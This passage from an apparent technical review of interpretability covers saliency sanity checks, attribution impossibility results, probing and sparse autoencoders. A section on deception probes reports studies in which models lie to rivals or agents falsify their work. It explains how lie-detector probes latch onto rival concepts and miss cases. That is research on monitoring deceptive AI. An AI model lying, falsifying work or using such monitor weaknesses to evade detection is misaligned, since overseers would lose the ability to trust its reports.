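*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports an early reply that integrated gradients should count as passing, because the signs of its scores carry meaning. The paper also identifies a problem with structural similarity, one of the measures of how alike two maps are. It proves that a map of random noise gets close to the best possible score, because noise doesn't resemble anything, including other noise. A method with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient, therefore looks more sensitive to the network than it is.

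In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observe that a picture of a digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network and a random one may therefore both respond mainly to the digit, in which case similar maps would be correct. So they built tasks in which the two networks should respond differently. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one, so it passed the sanity check on this task.

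Binder and colleagues note that randomizing from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should still give the lake no importance. Strong signals also tend to stay dominant after randomization. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the weights above them are random, the weaker group will have the larger effect on the next unit only about 6% of the time. Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around the randomized layers unchanged.

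Binder and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, in which they blurred the regions with the highest scores and checked how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than gradients and integrated gradients.

These replies weaken the 2018 result but don't overturn it. Yona and Greenfeld show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but a user with an ordinary photograph can't tell whether it does in that case. The argument about intact lower layers no longer applies once every layer is random, and even then the maps from guided backpropagation hadn't changed. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass.

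### The impossibility theorem

People often use importance scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. Would a higher credit score help this applicant get a loan? Does the watermark on an X-ray affect the diagnosis? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large family of methods, the scores alone can't guarantee better answers than guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

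- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- The method is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
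- The model could be almost anything. For any behavior near the input, the class of possible models includes ones that behave that way there and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be f(1) − f(0). The model f(x) = x outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. So does a model whose output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls in a straight line that passes through 1 at x = 1. The input therefore gets a score of 1 in both models, but if x increases slightly from 1, the first model's output rises and the second's falls.

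Bilodeau and colleagues show that this trick always works. For any behavior near the input and any score, some model has both. Suppose, then, that a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output will rise or fall. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct verdict on the least favorable rising model, and the sensitivity the same for falling models. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

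A coin toss already achieves ½ and ½, and no rule based on the scores can do better.

This is a worst-case result. Without other knowledge of the model, a positive score does not justify concluding that increasing the input will increase the output, and a score of zero does not justify concluding that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem leaves open whether these inferences are more reliable for networks trained in practice.

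Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the importance scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

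All of these methods still give the right answer if the model is linear, and the gradient also does for a small enough change. The user can also skip the scores and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for ten pixels of a possible watermark, assuming that the output can't change faster than the input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms.

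*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing about a model unless someone can vouch that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. It also questions whether such explanations, in their current form, could be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs, such as a person's income and spending, can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair. Equally accurate models can rely on either input, so a ranking that is faithful to each model may flip when someone retrains the model, and a ranking that never flips will be wrong about some of the models.

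### Why the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. For a network that sorts news stories by topic, the researchers then compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each pair of methods. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank. For a network that classifies photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

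Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, have an explanation for this. They show that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a linear function g to the model f around the input x₀:

g* = the g that minimizes E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, ℓ is the error of the fit, and E averages over the changes. The methods differ only in which changes they use (the neighborhood) and how they measure error (the loss).

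| Method | Neighborhood | What the fit has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts | The model's gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random shifts | The model's gradient |
| C-LIME (a LIME variant for continuous inputs) | Larger random shifts | The model's output |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled down by any amount | The model's gradient |
| Gradient × input | The whole input scaled down very slightly | The model's gradient |
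| LIME | Random parts deleted, with more weight on small deletions | The model's output |
| KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) | Random parts deleted, with weights from the Shapley formula | The model's output |
| Occlusion | One part deleted at a time | The model's output |

Two importance methods can rank inputs in opposite orders and both be right. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 6), with a baseline of zero, the gradient and SmoothGrad give scores of 3 and 1. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP give 3 and 6, because they multiply each weight by the input's value. The first ranking is right about small changes, since a small increase in x₁ raises the output more than an equal increase in x₂. The second is right about deletion, since deleting x₂ lowers the output more than deleting x₁.

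Krishna and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained to predict whether COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, rates a defendant high-risk or low-risk. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. LIME and KernelSHAP both delete parts of the input and match the model's outputs, and their rankings of patches in photographs had a correlation of 0.90.

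Two methods can disagree even when both compare the input with a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients raise both inputs together, so x₁ is always the smaller one and gets all the credit. Shapley values switch the inputs on one at a time, and the output stays at 0 until both are on, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

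With a linear model, we can at least convert one kind of score into the other. With a nonlinear one, no single list of scores will do for every purpose. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits in one neighborhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error of any g in the hypothesis space G, taken over all inputs.

For a linear model this is zero. For AND, it is the ¼ by which the best linear fit was off.

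The choice of perturbation also largely determines which method does best in an evaluation. Han and colleagues tested the methods on a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. When they zeroed out the features that each method rated least important, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients performed best. When they added random noise to those features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad performed best.

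The choice of neighborhood may not explain all of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for simpler models, and suggest that the methods fit a complicated model badly, each in a different way. Reporting the residual error would help separate the two causes, because if every method fits well in its own neighborhood, the disagreement must come from the choice of neighborhood. In practice, few people check this error. When the researchers showed users conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust, in 86% of responses they relied on arbitrary rules of thumb, such as a favorite method, or said they didn't know.

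### Scores for language models

These older methods are still in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares scores based on gradients, occlusion and simple surrogate models across six language models. The parts of the input are now the tokens of a prompt, and the output is usually the probability of the next token.

Most tests of these scores delete tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two such tests on models with up to 32 billion weights. It blanks out the highest-scoring tokens to see whether the probability of the correct next token falls sharply, then blanks out all the other tokens instead to see whether that probability is preserved.

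As with the older networks, how well a method scores depends on the test. In *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients do well on a hate-speech dataset when the researchers mask the top tokens, because they pick out openly abusive words, but they miss many tokens that matter only in context. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that integrated gradients often get low or even negative faithfulness scores. Each paper also introduces its own method, which does well in that paper's comparison, so the rankings deserve some caution.

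Some of the tests are also flawed because they use a token's score to set the probability that the token stays in the prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the prompt, and can look more faithful for that reason alone. The paper therefore compares methods only when they keep the same amount of information.

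*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from the source text for a biography. The language model can often write something plausible from memory, so removing even an important sentence may change the output little. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the sentence played no part.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a result similar to that of Bilodeau and colleagues. It applies SHAP and integrated gradients to 116 features from a sparse autoencoder instead of to tokens, then changes each feature inside the language model and measures the effect. The scores correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.26 to 0.28, but not significantly with its direction. The raw weights of a linear probe did better on direction, with a correlation of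 0.41. The scores therefore roughly indicate which features matter, but not whether strengthening a feature will push the output up or down.

Deleting tokens also produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a network's output may fall on an altered image simply because the network was never trained on such images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, under which scores are faithful only for a stated family of interventions and a stated margin of error, and only if the model's training included interventions of that kind. Scores based on masked tokens can therefore meet this standard only if the model was trained on masked text, however well they predict the effects of masking.

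## Concepts assigned to neurons and found by probes

Importance scores describe the parts of an input, but researchers also want to know what the parts of a network represent, such as whether a neuron responds to song titles. They can start from a neuron and look for a concept that fits it, or start from a concept and train a probe to find it in the activations. Either way, the answer depends on the data the researcher supplies, whether texts or images for labelling a neuron or labelled examples for training a probe.

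### Labels from the strongest examples

The usual way to label a neuron is to run many texts through the network, pick out the few that activate it most, and look for something they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with the final layer of BERT, which summarizes each sentence in 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

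To see how common this was, the researchers used four collections: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the activation space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

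| Ten sentences shown | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as single neurons did, even though a random direction mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions and nobody would expect it to stand for one thing. The patterns also changed with the texts, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

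Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. If the space were a map and the neuron were the direction east, the easternmost Quora questions would probably be near one another, so they would have something in common even if "east" had no meaning. The easternmost sentences from novels would be in a different part of the map and have something else in common. Consistent with this, the top sentences were more like near neighbors in sets where the annotators saw a pattern than in sets where they didn't. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

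BERT does have some meaningful directions. The researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within any one collection, 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections, but chance would produce that in about one in 13 million pairs if the collections were independent. So a few directions keep their meaning across kinds of text, and many more have a meaning only within one kind. The top ten sentences from a single collection aren't enough to distinguish the two, so the researchers recommend testing every label on several datasets. The same advice applies to automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features when the labels come from top-activating texts.

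### Images built to excite a unit

With image networks, researchers can construct the input themselves instead of relying on a collection of images. Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation. The resulting picture may look like feathers or a dog's face. The search covers all possible images, most of which look nothing like a photograph. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to images of random static. The optimizer may produce a plain grey square for this unit, although the images it responds to in practice look like static.

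Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the picture can be completely unrelated to what a unit normally does. They took a network trained to recognize objects and added a small circuit to it:

1. One existing unit responds to feathers and another to donuts.
2. A new classifier distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that appear during feature visualization. It was right 99.49% of the time.
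3. If the classifier detects a photograph, only the feather signal passes on to a final unit. Otherwise, only the donut signal does.

When given photographs, the final unit responds to feathers, but its visualization shows a donut. The same method could give every unit in the last layer a false visualization, including one of the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method, which needed no classifier, made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same visualization without changing that network's accuracy.

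These networks had been tampered with, which matters mainly to an auditor who doesn't trust the network's owner, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network. They compared the activations caused by photographs of a class, such as cats, with those caused by the visualization for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as similar as those caused by photographs of unrelated classes. Similarity rose only in the last third.

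Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least reveals little about its responses to other inputs. Suppose a unit's activation depends on one number x and rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. Both x¹⁰⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰ fit this description, but at x = ½ the first is almost 0 and the second almost 1. For neural networks in general, no interpretation of the two extreme inputs can guarantee a better prediction of a unit's activation than the midpoint between its lowest and highest activations. Like the theorem about importance scores, this is a worst-case result, and trained units may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

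### What a probe's accuracy shows

To train a probe, a researcher picks a concept, such as the tense of a sentence, and collects examples labelled with it. The network processes the examples with its weights fixed, and the probe learns to predict the labels from the activations. High accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information or that training put it there, as with the probe that predicted sentiment from a randomized BERT.

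Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a concept that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still distinguished past from present tense in the network's activations with 82.8% accuracy. The accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses, and guessing would give 50%.

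Much of this information came from the word representations that the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. When the networks started with random ones, accuracy fell to about 63% in both cases. But a network can also pick up useless information during training. In another experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe detected it well above chance.

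If a network does its task just as well after a researcher removes a concept from its activations, it didn't need that concept. Ravichander and colleagues warn that a drop in performance is harder to interpret, and they think a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one.

### How powerful a probe should be

A powerful enough probe, with enough training data, can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the whole input. Its accuracy may then say more about the probe than about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For the real task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label. If "dog" draws "adverb", every "dog" in the data is an adverb. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so the probe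 has to memorize the label of each word. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

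Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). The probe was almost as accurate (96.3%) when random weights replaced everything above ELMo's word representations, but its selectivity fell to 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognizing individual words, and probes on the second more on what ELMo has learned about grammar.

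Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view and recommend the most accurate probe available. They want to measure the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Any probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels before the representation is known, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average error in bits. A better probe has a smaller error, which gives a tighter bound. On this view, weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, although knowing a language involves memorizing many words.

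By their argument, if BERT gives every sentence different activations, each sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They accept the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but don't offer a way to measure this.

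Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do offer one. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. How many bits must she send so that Bob can reconstruct them? In one version, she sends the first t₁ of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on these labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

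L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block of labels | activations)

Here K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probe after i rounds of training. A label that the probe gives a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to encode, while one at 0.5 takes 1 bit. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well therefore produces a long message, even if its final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov's probe of ELMo's word representations scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on a control task with random labels, so accuracy alone favored the random labels. Message length favored the real labels, which took 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten sizes and shapes of probe, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight cases, while the message was shorter for the real task in all ten.

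The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Pimentel and colleagues also use a baseline, subtracting the information available from each word without its context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that choosing a probe this way is mathematically equivalent to using control tasks, apart from terms that don't affect the choice. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, questioning the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Activations usually identify the word, and a random label is a function of the word, so good performance on the control task may be partly due to the network. The same argument about capacity has since come up for alignment maps.

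Message length seems the most useful of these measures for determining what a network represents, because it counts both the error and the effort.

### Which concept did the probe find?

Control tasks guard against probes that memorize, but a probe can also learn a genuine property of the activations that happens to match the labels and isn't the one the researcher had in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls.

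The problem is more serious for probes meant to detect deception. Researchers usually report their performance as AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites earlier deception probes that reached 0.96 to 0.999, then describes a game in which a high score on the training data doesn't establish what the probe detects. A prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

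| Secret bit | Speaker | True answer | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |

If a researcher trains a probe for truth only on conversations with allies, the labels are identical to those for the required answer. Jayabahu trained such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, and its AUROC for truth on the rival conversations was 0.006. That looks as if the model had hidden or lost the truth. But the same probe, scored as a detector of the required answer, has an AUROC of 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth, so the information was still there. (It also had twice as many training examples, and it may simply have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.)

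This is a non-identifiability problem that more conversations with allies would not resolve. Jayabahu compared two probes in Llama-3.1-8B that were both right about every held-out ally conversation. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for rival concepts in eight existing probes for truth, lies and deception. They built three datasets, each of which sets truth against something that usually accompanies it:

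- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable. The researchers reversed this by showing the model examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

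All eight probes failed at least one test. Many also failed to flag falsehoods when the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a probe that tracks the character's beliefs has found a real concept, but not the one they wanted. They trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including cases where the true answer goes against an instruction, and it passed all three tests. This rules out three rival explanations, but not untested ones.

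Another difficulty is that deception probes may not track intent. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested deception probes on harmless falsehoods, in which the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers only, or translating a deceptive line that someone else had written. The probes often flagged these as deceptive, which suggests that they respond to falsehood or to the style of a deceptive text. "Deception" may also be too broad a label for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes with 16 different descriptions of deceptive behavior, and the probes' scores fell into five clusters.

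Defenders of these probes want more flexible ones and more varied training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model never puts into words. It also notes mixed results when probes are compared with monitors that read only the text. More flexible probes can also fit more rival concepts, so varied training data probably matter more than flexibility.

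Even a probe with a high AUROC may miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what the agents had done, so the probe can't have been reading the agents' intentions. It may well still be useful for auditing.

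## Sparse features learned from activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations, without the labelled examples that a probe needs. Researchers then try to work out what each direction means. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists some examples: directions in language models that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew text, and directions in protein models that correlate with binding sites.

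The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference if only a few concepts are present at a time. If the hypothesis is right, most neurons respond to a mixture of concepts, which an SAE is meant to separate.

### From activations to a dictionary

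An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder takes the activations x at one position in a text and computes a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is the activity of one dictionary entry, called a latent.
2. A sparsity constraint makes most of the numbers in z zero.
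3. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a constant.

In the original design, the sparsity constraint is part of the loss that training minimizes:

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j| ]

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes latent activity with weight λ. Newer designs replace or modify this penalty. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

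Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of typical size on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Each list of activations had 2,304 numbers, and the dictionary had 73,728 latents, 80 to 320 of which were active at a time. Nobody can label tens of thousands of latents by hand, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate each latent most and writes a short description.

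Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary is right. Without a sparsity constraint, any 2,304 independent directions could rebuild Gemma's activations perfectly. Requiring sparsity as well is not enough. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent at a time could also reconstruct activations perfectly. It could contain one entry for every list of activations, which would explain nothing.

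An SAE relies on three assumptions to find a good dictionary: concepts are directions, few are active at once, and one fixed list of concepts works for every input. It still returns a dictionary if any of these assumptions is false.

### The shapes an encoder can find

Hindupur and colleagues show that the choice of encoder adds its own assumptions. A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU has the same limitation. TopK keeps only the k latents with the largest values, so each latent is active in a region made of wedges that fan out from the origin. TopK latents can separate concepts that differ in direction, but every input gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated.

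To test this, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. They used the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector, to measure how well single latents picked out a cluster. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that no straight line could separate. In another experiment, the clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

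Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to the distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test. But SpaDE assumes that concepts lie far apart, and it can split one concept into needlessly narrow pieces. They don't claim that it is the best design in general, and they doubt that one exists.

Some concepts in real networks seem not to be represented as single directions. The months form a circle, as the weekdays do, and researchers have found "onion" features, where the size of an activation carries meaning as well as its direction. Refusing a request also seems to involve several directions. A concept that has its own direction may still not be separable from the others by a flat boundary, so a ReLU SAE can miss it even if the linear representation hypothesis is true.

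*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how a group of SAE latents can capture a curved concept if the space they span contains it. The reconstruction may then be excellent, but someone who labels the latents one at a time could see several weekday latents and not notice that the weekdays form a circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead builds its dictionary from subspaces.

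### Feature absorption

An SAE can learn the wrong latents even if every concept is a direction and few are active at once. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that this happens when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Ideally, the SAE would have one latent for "starts with S" and one for "short", and both would be active on the word "short". But the SAE can activate fewer latents if the "short" latent absorbs the other concept. To do this, it adds the S direction to the "short" latent and switches off the "starts with S" latent whenever the word is "short".

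The arithmetic is simple. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations on "short" are f₁ + f₂. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The "starts with S" latent is then active at only 1 − δ on this word, and the direction of the "short" latent becomes f₂ + δf₁. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

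which is perfect for every δ. The average charge for activity, before multiplying by λ, is

p(short) × (2 − δ) + p(other S words).

If 5% of inputs are "short" and 20% are other words with S, the charge falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Since the error is zero either way, training favors absorption. (This calculation lets the absorbing direction grow longer than 1. Many SAEs fix all directions at length 1, but absorption still pays, because one latent active at √2 ≈ 1.41 costs less than two active at 1.)

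Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept, as predicted. Milder absorption also occurred when the first concept appeared with the second 95% of the time.

The "short" example comes from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One of its latents seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Another latent responded to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants. Its direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with a probe for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating this latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. That effect depended on the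 S direction, because ablation no longer had a significant effect after the researchers removed that direction from the latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, and they think their measure probably underestimates it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception, for example. The label might be right for every example a person checks, while the latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent has absorbed. People who label a latent from its strongest examples can't discover this, because the missed cases never appear among them.

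### Dictionary size

Researchers choose the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the choice affects which concepts they find. A latent for words starting with L may split into one for uppercase "L" and one for lowercase "l" in a larger or sparser SAE. This is mostly harmless, since both are easy to recognize, but it is unclear whether any size gives the network's true list of concepts.

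Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace latents that the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The entries of larger dictionaries aren't basic units, though. When they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, many of these directions turned out to be combinations of simpler ones. An earlier experiment of this kind split a latent for "Einstein" into latents such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues still think that SAEs may be useful, and suggest picking a size to suit the task.

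Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstruction and latents that were easier to describe, so these usual measures of quality would favor the largest size. But in most designs, larger dictionaries also had more absorption and did worse at keeping different concepts in different latents. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time. Its absorption hardly worsened with size, but its reconstruction was slightly worse than that of the best designs, so someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would not have picked it.

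Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents. More data won't necessarily fix this, since different sets of latents may reconstruct the activations equally well.

### Automatic labels for a random network

Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to randomized language models and used another language model to label the latents automatically. To score a description, they showed a language model texts with some tokens marked and asked which markings fitted the description. They scored 100 latents for each SAE.

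They also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word got new random numbers as its input, so "dog" looked different each time. The descriptions then scored close to chance. In the other randomized networks, a word always had the same input numbers, which seems to be enough for good scores. The latents in those networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, and such latents are easy to describe.

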